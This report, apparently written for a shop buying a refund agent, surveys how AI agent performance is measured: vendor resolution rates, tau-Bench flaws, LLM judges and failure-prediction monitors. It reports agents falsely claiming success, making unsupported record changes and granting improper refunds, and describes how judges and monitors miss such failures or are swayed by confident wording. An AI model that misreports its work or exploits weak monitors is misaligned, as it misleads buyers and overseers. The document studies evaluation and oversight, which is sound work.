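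Zendesk's second rate is higher because the company added "contained" resolutions to the numerator, as described in *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026). A contained resolution is a meaningful request that the agent handled without human involvement or follow-up, while a "verified" one has additional signals that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. In this example, the change raises the rate by almost 12 points without any change in the agent's work. Zendesk warned buyers to expect a rise, and it shows the two categories separately. It also recalculated up to two years of past conversations, so the trend line is consistent but may no longer match reports a buyer saved earlier.

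The resolution rate also depends on which sessions are counted. Microsoft's bot resolution rate is the share of all sessions that were resolved, including sessions in which the user never engaged. Copilot Studio's pie chart counts only resolved, escalated and abandoned sessions. If the shop's agent also sent an opening message to 250 visitors who ignored it, 700 resolutions would give a rate of 56% by the first method and 70% by the second.

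One Intercom customer did this kind of check on real conversations. *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025), a post on the company's forum, reports that Fin was involved in 40 tickets over four weeks and marked 16 of them (40%) as resolved. The customer read those 16 and judged that Fin had not solved nine of them. That leaves seven, or 17.5% of the 40 tickets (the post gives 12.5%, apparently an arithmetic slip). This is a tiny sample from an annoyed customer, so it can't show how often Fin's count is wrong elsewhere, but it does show that customers can check the count with little work.

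### Satisfaction and answer quality

Microsoft's satisfaction score is an average out of five across sessions in which the user answered a survey. If 50 of the shop's 1,000 customers respond, 45 with five stars and five with one, the score is 4.6 whatever happened to the other 950. Even if every customer responded, the score would measure satisfaction rather than correctness. A customer who is refunded £400 for a £40 kettle has good reason to give five stars, while one whose late return the agent correctly refuses may give one.

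For answer quality, Copilot Studio has an AI model rate a sample of answered questions as "Good" or "Poor". The percentages cover only the sampled answers, so questions the agent failed to answer don't affect them. The ratings are based on completeness, relevance and groundedness (whether the answer rests on the agent's sources). Because they cover only the answer, "I've refunded £400 for your coffee machine" could do well on all three if the order database lists that machine at £400, even though the agent chose the wrong order.

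### Correct records without evidence

Researchers usually measure task completion more strictly than vendors do. On τ-Bench, a widely used test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline or a shop, the agent generally has to leave the database in the state specified by an answer key. That check would catch the £400 refund, but not an agent that reached the correct state without a good reason to make the change.

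*Tracing What Agents Change When Required Information Is Missing* introduces a test called APIFault. The test causes a lookup the task depends on to fail, but leaves unchanged the task, the tools, the simulated customer and the scoring. It then covers everything the agent does afterward. A change to the records counts as supported only if it is based on a successful tool result or on a detail the rules allow the agent to take from the customer. In airline tasks, agents that tried to work around the failed lookup could still complete the task while making unsupported changes.

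The completion rate can stay high when a lookup fails because the agent often guesses the missing information correctly. If the shop's order lookup fails 100 times, the agent refunds whatever price each customer states, and 95 customers state it correctly, then 95% of the refunds will match the ledger's expected values, even though the agent had no evidence for any of the 100. It would also refund a dishonest customer, and the completion rate would show this problem only after enough customers had lied.

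In the APIFault tests, rules that make the agent stop, hand over or verify again reduced unsupported changes, but they also led to more escalation and less autonomous work. A buyer that adopts such a rule may therefore see its completion rate fall as its agent becomes safer. *AgentFaultBench* (2026) addresses this by reporting two scores, one that requires only the correct final state and one that also requires the prescribed checks and no unsupported claim of completion. However, an agent can fail the stricter one by formatting its report incorrectly. The paper also notes that stopping to report a refused permission may be the right response, even though the task then fails.

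*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) measured how many apparent successes involved broken procedures. GPT-5 read each τ-Bench transcript alongside the policy and the task's requirements, and checked whether the agent had obeyed the policy, described the policy accurately, done what it claimed, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. An apparent success counted only if it passed all six checks.

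| Agent | Retail, original | Retail, after checks | Airline, original | Airline, after checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

A shop choosing between Kimi and Mistral on the original retail score would have picked Mistral, which did worse once procedure counted. Across models, 27% to 78% of successes failed at least one check. That range overstates the serious harm, because misquoting a rule disqualified a run just as giving a forbidden refund did. The researchers reviewed all 131 flagged airline successes by hand and confirmed the flag in about 94% to 95% of them, but that review couldn't count violations that GPT-5 had missed.

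Completion rates are also noisy. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, found that two runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, even with every tool working. Removing a tool still clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%, but timeouts and corrupted results caused no drop that stood out from this variation. If the shop's order database started returning plausible but wrong prices, the completion rate might not change enough for anyone to notice.

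### What the τ-Bench logs revealed

Answer keys can also be wrong. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined runs by 13 models on τ-Bench's 50 airline tasks. The researchers looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed and tasks on which stronger agents did relatively worse. Two AI models then compared the logs of failed runs with the policy and the answer key, and the researchers checked every task by hand.

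Half the tasks were flawed. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy, so an agent that properly refused a cancellation could fail for refusing. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and another eight had database or grading errors. The main score was pass^5, the share of tasks that an agent gets right on all five attempts. It averaged 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% on the 25 sound tasks. Since the two halves are the same size, the flawed half must have averaged about 1.6%. The flawed tasks lowered every agent's score and barely separated good agents from bad ones. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaderboard now uses a cleaned set of 26 tasks.

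The faulty keys also complicate the findings of Cao and colleagues, who used the same benchmark. If a task can be passed only by breaking the policy, some of the violations they reported in the airline tasks may result from errors in the benchmark.

The logs also lowered confidence in some agents. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to make an exception to the rules. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old, had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade, though 13 tasks are too few for a precise ratio. A shop that compared only the pass^5 scores would have missed this difference.

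AI models were useful for checking these logs, but they flagged too many tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 of the 25 flawed tasks and wrongly flagged nine others, while GPT-5 found 23 and wrongly flagged 12. Human reviewers disagreed too, with Amazon researchers reaching a different verdict on nine of the 50 tasks in a separate manual review.

### How often AI judges agree with people

An AI judge is a model that reads a record of a run and decides whether the agent succeeded. Its accuracy varies with the evidence it is given and the kind of failure it has to detect.

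In one test, the best LLM judges were probably about as reliable as one careful person. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six judging methods with five models on 931 runs in which agents operated phone apps. The judges matched the final human labels between 76.4% and 90.9% of the time, while pairs of human annotators agreed 88.4% of the time before they discussed their differences. One of the methods, taken from AgentRewardBench, a 2025 test of judges for web agents, scored between 82.8% and 89.3%.

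Overall accuracy may not show whether a judge tends to pass failed runs or fail successful ones, and the first error is more dangerous for oversight. Wang and colleagues found that some models were permissive judges and others were conservative. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, a 2026 test of agents that work with images, the strictest of four judges passed two of the 56 runs that at least two of three people had failed, a false-pass rate of 3.6%. A shop using that judge would be more likely to underestimate its agent than overestimate it.

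Written grading instructions can help judges agree with people. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave judges notes on what each subgoal required and measured this agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.84 to 0.92. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers counted every case that people found ambiguous as agreement with the judge.

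Judges do much worse when the failed run looks like a successful one. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* asked five models to distinguish real successes from runs in which a customer-service agent falsely claimed success. No combination of model and instructions exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, even when the judge received the full task specification. The judges gave too much weight to confident closing messages. They also tended to rate an agent that admitted failure as more likely to have failed than one that had failed and denied it, so admitting failure could lower an agent's quality score even when the results were the same.

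A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When the researchers moved it between airline and retail without retraining, its AUROC fell to about 0.7, so the shop would need labelled examples of its own. The paper also reports that if staff reviewed the riskiest 10% of runs, the classifier would find 72% of false successes and the best judge only 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge because, going by the precision figures, false successes were about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of the runs could have found only about 22% of the false successes.

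The phone judges probably did better in part because they saw screenshots, which show what happened in the app. The customer-service judges mostly read an account that included the agent's own claims. Earlier research that Wang and colleagues summarise found other biases, including a preference for longer answers and for output from the judge's own model.

### Targets and payment

When people's pay or a vendor's revenue depends on a measure, they have a reason to raise it in the easiest way, a problem often called Goodhart's law. Zendesk's training for administrators and customer-service leaders includes planning for automated resolution rates of 80% or more. The shop's agent is at 70% under Fin's definition, and its manager could reach 80% by telling the agent never to ask clarifying questions. If the 100 customers who left after a question now leave after a guess, they count as assumed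 resolutions, even if every guess is wrong.

The invoice would rise too. At $0.99 each, 700 resolutions cost $693, including $118.80 for wrong answers, and the 100 guesses would add $99. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom's fuller billing guide, lists cases in which the company charges even though a person stepped in. For instance, if Fin has answered and the customer hasn't asked for more help, the charge stands even if an employee joins or closes the conversation. In May 2025, Intercom told customers at an event that an employee's reply would cancel the charge. After bosbeest cited this on the forum, the company said the statement was wrong.

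Forrester's *Zendesk Relate 2026 Showed Why Agentic Customer Service Starts With Knowledge* argues that charging for verified resolutions aligns the vendor's business with the buyer's results. This is better than charging per message, which would reward the vendor for longer conversations. But the alignment depends on how good the verification is, and the vendor that sends the bill also does the verifying. Zendesk itself has warned that vendors who optimise for deflection are "scaling false success". Because Zendesk bills only for verified resolutions, a buyer can calculate a stricter resolution rate than the dashboard's by dividing billed resolutions by all conversations.

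Developers can use a judge's score as a reward in training, so that the agent learns to raise that score. Wang and colleagues found that more accurate judges produced better phone agents. A judge that favours confident language could teach an agent to sound confident. In a preliminary test, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, and this changed the verdicts of judges and classifiers in roughly 20% to 25% of cases.

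### What the scores are good for

Scoring every conversation is practical because each score takes little computing. Wang and colleagues' simplest judge used about 3,500 tokens (word fragments) per run with GPT-5-mini, and it matched or beat most of the elaborate methods. A clerk would need 50 hours a month to review the shop's 1,000 conversations at three minutes each.

An imperfect judge can also expose a large change, provided its errors stay about the same. If $s$ is the true share of right answers, $a$ the share of right answers that the judge passes and $b$ the share of wrong answers that it passes, the displayed pass rate is

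$$q = as + b(1-s).$$

In the worked example, $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.5. The agent was right in 580 of the 700 conversations it answered, or about 83%, and the displayed rate is also about 83%. If a faulty update cut the true rate to 60%, the displayed rate would fall to 74%. This drop understates the damage but would be hard to miss. A fall in the true rate from 83% to 81% would lower the displayed rate by only 0.8 points, which could easily pass for normal weekly variation.

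Staff can estimate $a$ and $b$ by checking some passed and some failed conversations against the ledger, and then recover the true rate:

$$s = \frac{q-b}{a-b}.$$

With a displayed rate of 74%, this gives $(0.74 - 0.5)/(0.9 - 0.5) = 0.6$, the correct figure. They would have to repeat the check whenever the judge or the agent changes, since either change could alter the error rates. They also need to check the outcome itself, because a clerk who reads only the transcript may believe the same false claims as the judge.

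Vendors now make it easier to draw such a sample. Intercom lets buyers open the conversations behind its billed outcomes, and Zendesk (2026) added a table of the tickets it counts as automated resolutions. If the shop checked 200 of its 700 supposed resolutions at random, it would expect to find about 34 wrong ones, enough to estimate the error rate to within about five percentage points. Estimating the rate of rare failures takes a far larger sample. If only 2% of resolutions were wrong, a sample of 200 would contain about four wrong ones on average, but could contain one or eight by chance.

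## Which signals predict that a run will fail?

Checking a random sample of runs shows how often an agent fails, but not which of the unchecked runs failed. A good warning signal would direct staff to those runs, ideally before the money leaves the shop's account. Possible signals are the agent's stated confidence, the probabilities its model assigns to the words it writes, the length of the run, tool errors, changes of plan, and trained predictors that combine several of these. A buyer could use them to decide which tasks to give the agent, which finished runs to check, or when to interrupt a run in progress. A signal that works for one of these decisions can be useless for another.

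Developers of such predictors often report AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94. Suppose the shop sets a signal to flag 10% of good runs, and the scores of good and failed runs follow bell curves of equal width. Flagging at random would catch 10% of the failures. A signal with an AUROC of 0.55 would catch about 14%, one with 0.75 about 37%, and one with 0.85 about 57%.

### What buyers can see today

Run length and tool errors already appear on dashboards or in traces. Changes of plan are visible when the vendor includes the agent's written reasoning in the trace. The agent usually states its confidence only if asked, but a buyer that controls the agent's instructions can request a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each action.

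Token probabilities are harder to get. A language model assigns a probability to each word fragment it might write next, and a string of low probabilities can indicate uncertainty. Matsnev (2026) points out in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* that most commercial services return neither these probabilities nor the model's internal states. Most buyers therefore have to ask the agent how sure it is. Trained predictors typically need at least a few hundred past runs with known outcomes, which the shop could assemble from its ledger.

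### Hard tasks and failing runs

A predictor can achieve a high AUROC by recognising hard tasks, without recognising which runs will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, North Carolina State University, 2026) illustrates this with two bugs in Django, a web framework. The same agent tried to fix each bug ten times. It failed once on the easier bug and nine times on the harder one.

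A predictor that uses no data from the run itself could give every attempt at the easier bug a risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the harder one a risk of 0.9. There are ten failed runs and ten successful ones, so its AUROC depends on 100 pairs, each with one failure and one success.

| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Credit for correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder bug | Easier bug | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
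| Harder bug | Harder bug | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
| Easier bug | Easier bug | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
| Easier bug | Harder bug | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 90 |

The AUROC across all 20 runs is 0.90. Within either bug it is 0.50, because all ten attempts at the same bug have the same score. The predictor would help a manager decide which bug to give the agent, but not whether to stop an attempt in progress.

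If $w$ is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same task, then

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}},$$

where $A_{\text{within}}$ is the AUROC for those pairs and $A_{\text{cross}}$ the AUROC for all the others. In the Django example $w$ is 0.18, and $0.18 \times 0.5 + 0.82 \times (81/82) = 0.90$. The share shrinks as researchers add tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed about 164,000 recorded runs from four collections, and in each of them more than 99.93% of the pairs compared different tasks or different models. In one collection, with 500 tasks and ten attempts at each, $w$ was 0.00068. A monitor that went from guessing to perfect within every task would gain only 0.0003 on the pooled score there, if its ranking of different tasks stayed the same. The usual headline figure therefore reveals almost nothing about whether a monitor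 can tell a failing run from a good run of the same task.

Task difficulty alone produces AUROC scores as high as the published ones. On 80,036 coding runs, a predictor that used only how often the same model had failed its other attempts at the same task scored 0.945 when all tasks were pooled, but exactly 0.50, or chance level, when runs were compared within the same task. In a later version of τ-Bench, the customer-service test, results from other attempts at the same task also predicted failure, with a median AUROC of 0.855 across 18 combinations of subject area, model and settings.

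An agent's past record on a task can help customers decide what to delegate. In a collection covering 17 models and ten kinds of work, an agent's record on the same task scored 0.894 at predicting failure, while features of the current run scored 0.726. Combining them raised the score only to 0.923. For the shop, a table of past failures by type of request might predict failure better than anything in the trace. If refunds go wrong far more often for customers with several recent orders, the shop can send those cases to a clerk from the start.

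A shop's requests seldom repeat exactly, though, so its categories would be coarser than a benchmark's tasks, and a new type of request has no record. Predictions based on the text of a bug report and the name of the software project had an AUROC of only about 0.60 on unfamiliar coding tasks. An earlier predictor that the study cites reached 0.841 on such tasks by using a richer description of each one.

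### Warnings early in a run

The shop needs a signal that separates good and bad runs of the same task while there is still time to interrupt. The North Carolina State team tested several signals, and the early ones reached only 0.50 to 0.55 within a task.

One was EarlyEval, a published monitor for detecting failing coding runs early. Its pooled AUROC was as high as 0.72 before the agent had taken any action, which could only reflect the task. Within tasks, it scored 0.49 to 0.52 after one step and stayed below 0.58 even at the end of the run. The researchers also rebuilt Automata, a predictor that turns each run into a simplified map of the agent's activities. Their version matched the original's pooled score of about 0.80 on complete runs but scored 0.507 within tasks after one turn. Reading the model's internal states didn't help either, as scores averaged about 0.51.

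These results rule out a strong early signal in the data tested, but there could still be a weak one. In some collections, prediction improved as the runs went on. Among coding runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.51 after the first turn to 0.60 after the tenth. In another collection, from a stronger model, the AUROC stayed at 0.50 through twenty turns.

Failures of weaker agents were easier to spot. Among the 17 models, within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The models differ in more than ability, so this comparison doesn't prove that ability is the cause. But if the pattern holds, a buyer that upgrades to a better agent will see fewer failures, and those that remain will be harder to tell from successful runs.

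Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then replayed recorded runs to find out when stopping early would help. The goal of each simulated policy was to solve as many of 250 tasks as possible with a fixed number of tokens. Stopping a run after five turns saved the rest of its tokens, but wasted those turns if the run would have succeeded. When the team added the Automata monitor to a policy that already chose its tasks well, the policy solved between 0.6 and 4.2 fewer tasks, a difference that could be due to chance.

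The team also simulated better monitors. Stopping runs began to help when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or about 0.93 with 5 million. In a second collection, even a perfect monitor did not help at budgets between 2 and 10 million. Choosing which tasks to work on helped much more. With 2 million tokens, a policy that started from another model's results solved 162 of 500 tasks, compared with 53 for a policy that took the tasks in turn.

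Those thresholds apply to saving computing costs, where a false alarm throws away a good run. If a shop pauses a £400 payment by mistake, a clerk might need only three minutes to compare the order with the email and release the payment, so a weaker signal could be worth using. But a signal at 0.55 would do little better than picking payments at random, and holding every payment above a certain amount would be simpler.

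### Asking the agent how sure it is

Agents give confident answers about work that fails. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 difficult software tasks. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after |
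|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The estimates were high overall, and the AUROCs show that they were barely lower for the failures, so they were of little use for predicting which runs would fail. Estimates made before the work began ranked the tasks slightly better than reviews of the finished code, but with only 100 tasks, that difference could be chance. If it is real, plausible-looking solutions may have reassured the reviewer. In one case, the estimate before the work was 45%, with a specific worry about a missing technical detail. The estimate rose to 82% after a review of the finished code, but the code failed.

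A drop in the model's confidence during the run was no better at predicting failure. Estimates of success fell as the work progressed in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, by about the same amount whether the run later succeeded or failed. A manager who saw this drop on a dashboard would therefore have little reason to intervene.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points, at roughly twice the cost. For Claude, the instruction also raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64. For GPT, it lowered all the estimates about equally, and a simple statistical correction would have improved calibration more. All three models are old, and newer ones may judge their work better.

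Signals predict failure much better for agents that search the web for answers. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on three sets of hard research questions, with eight attempts at each question. The agents reported a confidence score with every action. At the final step, this score had an average AUROC of 0.85, ranging from 0.74 to 0.92 across the 15 combinations of model and question set. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities averaged above 0.60, and all were still below 0.70 when the run was 90% complete.

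Changes of plan explain much of this jump. In one run, the agent had to find a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, switched to headmasters with a Nobel-winning pupil, then combined the two. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over those four searches, then rose to 95% after the combined search led to the right man. The early confidence levels were for searches the agent later abandoned. On the hardest set of English questions, 87% of runs contained at least one such switch, and the average was 8.5 per run.

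A low score midway may therefore reflect a bad idea that the agent is about to drop. In successful runs, the final score was on average 15 points above the average for the first 70% of the run, while in failed runs it was 6 points below. In the main tests, the researchers asked at each step how useful that step would be, which might by itself explain why the early scores predicted so little. But they found the same pattern when they tried two other wordings, both about the final answer, on one model.

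Changes of plan matter less when actions have lasting effects. On a set of command-line tasks, where the agent edits files and changes settings, the agent changed plans in only half the runs. Midway confidence on these tasks had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78. A refund agent also makes lasting changes, so the shop might learn more from its midway scores than from those of a research agent, though nobody in these studies tested refunds.

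### Would the 0.85 survive within tasks?

The average AUROC of 0.85 comes from comparing runs of different questions, so part of it probably reflects how hard the questions are. An agent may finish every attempt at an obscure question with less confidence than it has after any attempt at an easy one. Li and colleagues did not report a within-question AUROC, although they could have calculated one from the eight attempts per question.

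Their closest check divided one model's runs into hard, medium and easy questions. Five steps after the last change of plan, the AUROC was 0.74 for hard questions, 0.82 for medium and 0.77 for easy ones. Just before that change, it was between 0.49 and 0.57. With all the questions pooled, the same model's AUROC at the final step was 0.915. These figures come from different points in the run, so the difference between the pooled and grouped figures does not exactly measure the effect of difficulty. Each group also mixes different questions. In the hard group, fewer than 5% of attempts succeeded, so most comparisons between a successful and a failed attempt must have involved different questions.

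Final confidence therefore probably contains some information about the particular run, with a within-task AUROC above 0.50 but below 0.85. A plausible reason is that a research agent at the end of its search has either found a page that fits every clue or failed to find one. The reviewers in the study by Kaddour and colleagues had less evidence, because they could read the code but not run it. If so, the shop can expect an agent's confidence to be useful only when the agent has seen evidence that would distinguish a right refund from a wrong one, and an agent that never noticed the second order has not.

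Whether the figure holds up matters less for choosing which finished runs to check. If low confidence points to hard questions that usually end in wrong answers, a reviewer who opens those runs will still find many errors. Whether it holds up matters more for retries, where the agent has to recognise which of its attempts at a question was wrong, and for a buyer whose tasks are all similar. Li and colleagues found that restarting runs with low final confidence gave more correct answers than asking the agent to reconsider midway, for a similar number of steps.

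A larger share of their alarms would be false in a business with few failures. About 62% of the research runs failed. When the researchers flagged runs with final confidence below 90%, they caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged runs had failed. Those figures imply that they also flagged about 17% of the good runs. If the shop's agent failed in 2% of 10,000 runs and the same rule flagged the same shares of failed and good runs, it would flag 152 failures and about 1,660 good runs, so only about one flagged run in 12 would have failed.

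### Percentages that mean what they say

Confidence scores can also be wrong by different amounts at different stages. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, asked an older open model, at each step of 300 research questions, to estimate its chance of success. At the first step the estimate was on average 17 percentage points too low, and at the sixth and last possible step it was 32 points too high. Averaging across steps hid both errors. Correcting the scores with a single formula for all steps made the overall figures look nearly perfect but didn't remove the late overconfidence. A dashboard that reports one calibration figure for the whole agent could therefore be most misleading near the end of a run, when a buyer is about to accept the work.

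*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026), a study from Salesforce's research group, shows how far calibration can improve without much better ranking. The researchers turned the token probabilities of each run into 48 features, such as how much the probabilities varied within a step and how they changed between steps. A simple statistical model then used these features to estimate the run's chance of success. The most informative features usually came from the first and last steps.

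On one set of expert-level questions, correction cut the average gap between confidence and actual success from 66 percentage points to 3. The AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. It reached 0.71 and 0.75 on two other sets. The corrected percentages were accurate on average but gave limited help in choosing which answers to check. The paper warns that a good calibrator could create a false sense of security about a flawed agent.

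The corrections also depended on the kind of task. A calibrator trained on one set of exam questions had an average gap of 50 points on the expert-level questions, while one trained on those expert-level questions had a gap of 3 points. A calibrator trained on seven varied sets carried over better, with a gap of 12 points and an AUROC of 0.65 on general assistant tasks it had not seen. The shop should therefore treat a general-purpose calibrator's percentages as provisional until it has checked a sample against its ledger.

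A single percentage also combines different kinds of doubt. The refund agent may be sure how to send a payment but unsure which order the customer means. Matsnev asked agents to report these separately, and to ask the user a question when the request seemed incomplete. Across five models on simulated household tasks, this scored 73% higher than a single confidence score on a combined measure of asking when necessary and staying silent otherwise. Half the tasks lacked a necessary detail by design, so a shop with clearer requests might see more needless questions. But doubt about the request appears before the agent sends any money, and it is directly relevant to the kettle and the coffee machine.

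### Long runs and signs of difficulty

Failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones, partly because a struggling agent keeps trying. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) recorded an agent attempting 361 tasks on a desktop computer. It succeeded at 290 and failed at 71, but claimed success at the end of 64 of the failures. The total number of tokens it wrote, regardless of their content, predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.802.

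The agent's reasoning often showed signs of difficulty that its final report left out. The researchers searched the reasoning for phrases such as "going in circles" and "not working", and found at least one in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones. Flagging every run with such a phrase would mark 190 runs, of which 59 (31%) failed, compared with 20% of all runs. How often the phrases appeared predicted failure better than whether they appeared at all (AUROC 0.76), though longer runs gave the agent more chances to use them.

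CURA, the alarm that the team built, combines six signals at each step. They include recent phrases of difficulty, the number of tokens, unusual timing and unexpected changes on the screen. CURA compares each signal with its normal range in successful runs and adds them into a risk score $S_t$ for step $t$. It then keeps a running total:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + S_t - 0.5).$$

A series of bad steps raises the total, and ordinary steps bring it back towards zero. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold. The team set this threshold using only successful runs, so that false alarms would stay below a chosen limit. With a limit of 10%, the threshold was about 17. If every step scored 2, the alarm would sound on the twelfth step.

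At that setting, CURA caught 42% of failures, typically 31 steps before the run ended, and falsely flagged 6.6% of successes. On data held back for testing, it caught 41%, while alarms based only on tokens or steps caught 34%. After the run finished, however, CURA's combined score of 0.828 was not clearly better than the token count's 0.802. A buyer that only wants to choose finished runs for review could start by sorting them by length.

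The formula also shows why the alarm misses failures in short runs. In a run of five steps, the risk score would have to average almost 4 to trigger it. CURA caught 61% of failures on tasks that used several applications, 22% on browser tasks, and none on media-player or document tasks. In one document task, the agent carried out its plan smoothly, but the plan assumed the wrong style requirements. A run that refunded the wrong order would probably look just as smooth.

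Stopping every flagged run saved 28% of the tokens but lowered the success rate from 80% to 72%, because some of those runs would have recovered. Handing flagged runs to a stronger model raised the success rate to 84.5%, though part of that gain may come from the second attempt. Interrupting a run therefore works better if someone or something can take over the task. The buyer would also need to reset the threshold for flagging runs after a change of model, because the rate of false alarms tripled when the team switched to a stronger planning model.

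The main data had only one run per task, so the study can't be used to separate task difficulty from warning signs in the run itself. Predictions made before the agent acted had an AUROC of 0.69, which suggests that difficulty contributed to some of the risk. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that, among runs of the same task, length so far had an AUROC of only 0.50 during the first ten turns, no better than chance. They also cite an analysis of 9,374 coding runs in which each agent's failures were longer than its successes, but the pattern often reversed when different agents attempted the same task. The shop should therefore compare an agent's run lengths with that agent's past runs on similar requests, not with another agent's runs.

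Final length can also make a predictor look better than it is. In Lin and colleagues' test, 77% of three-step runs succeeded, compared with 13% of runs that reached the six-step limit. Testing a predictor "25% of the way through" a run requires knowing the run's final length, which nobody knows while it is still going. When the North Carolina State team replaced such a checkpoint with a fixed number of turns, Automata's score fell from 0.63 to 0.57. A buyer comparing vendors' monitors should ask for results at fixed steps or times.

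### Tool errors and bad results

Visible tool errors deserve attention, but they only weakly predict the final outcome, because agents often recover from them and some failures produce no visible errors. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues built predictors that used error words, repetition and the variety of tools, among other features, but these reached only 0.54 within coding tasks after five turns.

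A tool that returns plausible but wrong information can do more damage than one that returns nothing. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents accurate search results, misleading ones or none. On questions that required several facts, a small model scored 44.8 out of 100 with accurate results, 22.3 with none and 4.7 with results from the wrong pages.

The researchers then tried to predict failure from the first search alone, using simple features such as how many words the question shared with the title of the page returned. The predictor reached AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.85 for two small models, or about 0.75 without the most obviously irrelevant results. This is compatible with the finding that early warnings are weak. The researchers had deliberately given some runs good evidence and others bad, so the predictor could succeed by recognising the bad evidence.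 In ordinary repeated attempts at a task, the tools work the same way each time and offer no such clue.

The predictor also failed when only the tool's first result was misleading and later ones were accurate, with its AUROC falling to 0.516. The models were small and are now old, and the team did not test the predictor on larger ones. The result is still useful for catching some faults at the first step. If the refund agent asks for a customer's orders and receives someone else's, a simple comparison of names can catch the error, and the shop should pause the run until someone has checked the database. The agent's tone is a poor substitute for that comparison. In the same tests, a model that hedged more in its first step was more likely to fail, because it expressed doubt and then followed the bad evidence anyway.

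Li and colleagues found that repeated failed searches were a more general early sign of failure. A second model monitored one agent's research runs for this sign. Halfway through the runs, it had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. By the end, the agent's confidence was the better predictor, at 0.93 compared with 0.81. The study tested only one pair of models on one set of questions, and the comparison was across questions, but it suggests that an outside monitor may be more useful during a run and the agent's own confidence more useful afterward.

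### From failed runs to losses

Benchmarks usually count a run as failed if the answer is wrong or the software doesn't pass its tests, and they give every failure equal weight, even though some failures harm the buyer more than others. If the refund agent crashes before making a payment, the customer may only have to write again, but if it refunds the wrong order, the shop may lose £400.

The shop should therefore multiply the chance of failure by its cost. A £400 refund with a 2% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of £8, while a £40 refund with a 10% chance has an expected loss of £4. A dashboard that sorts only by chance of failure would put the £40 refund first.

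The AUROCs in the table below compare runs across tasks unless marked otherwise. They come from tests of coding, research, desktop work and customer service, so they indicate which signals are worth trying. The shop would still have to measure how well those signals work on its own refunds.

| Signal | What it predicts | When | How well | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past failures on the same task | Which tasks are hard | Before the run | 0.75–0.95; 0.50 within a task | Which tasks to delegate |
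| Doubt about whether the request is complete | Whether the agent needs to ask a question | Before an action | 73% better than a single confidence score on one combined measure | When to interrupt, by asking the customer |
| Trained predictors, early | Mostly task difficulty | First few steps | 0.50–0.55 within a task | Which tasks to delegate; too weak for interrupting |
| Stated confidence, midway | How the current approach is going | Halfway | Up to 0.60 on average in research; 0.66–0.78 on command-line tasks | Not reliable enough to interrupt research runs; worth testing where actions have lasting effects |
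| Mismatched tool results | Whether the agent is working from bad evidence | From the first step | 0.75–0.85; 0.52 if later results are accurate | When to interrupt and check the tool |
| Phrases showing difficulty or a change of plan | Long, visible struggles | Measured over the whole run | 0.76 | Which finished runs to check |
| Combined alarm (CURA) | Long, visible struggles | Typically 31 steps before the end | Catches 42% of failures, with 6.6% false alarms | When to interrupt and hand over the task |
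| Run length | Struggles and hard tasks | After the run | 0.80 on desktop tasks; early length scores 0.50 within a task | Which finished runs to check |
| Token probabilities, combined | Wrong final answers | After the run | 0.64–0.75 on three question sets | Which finished runs to check, if the vendor supplies them |
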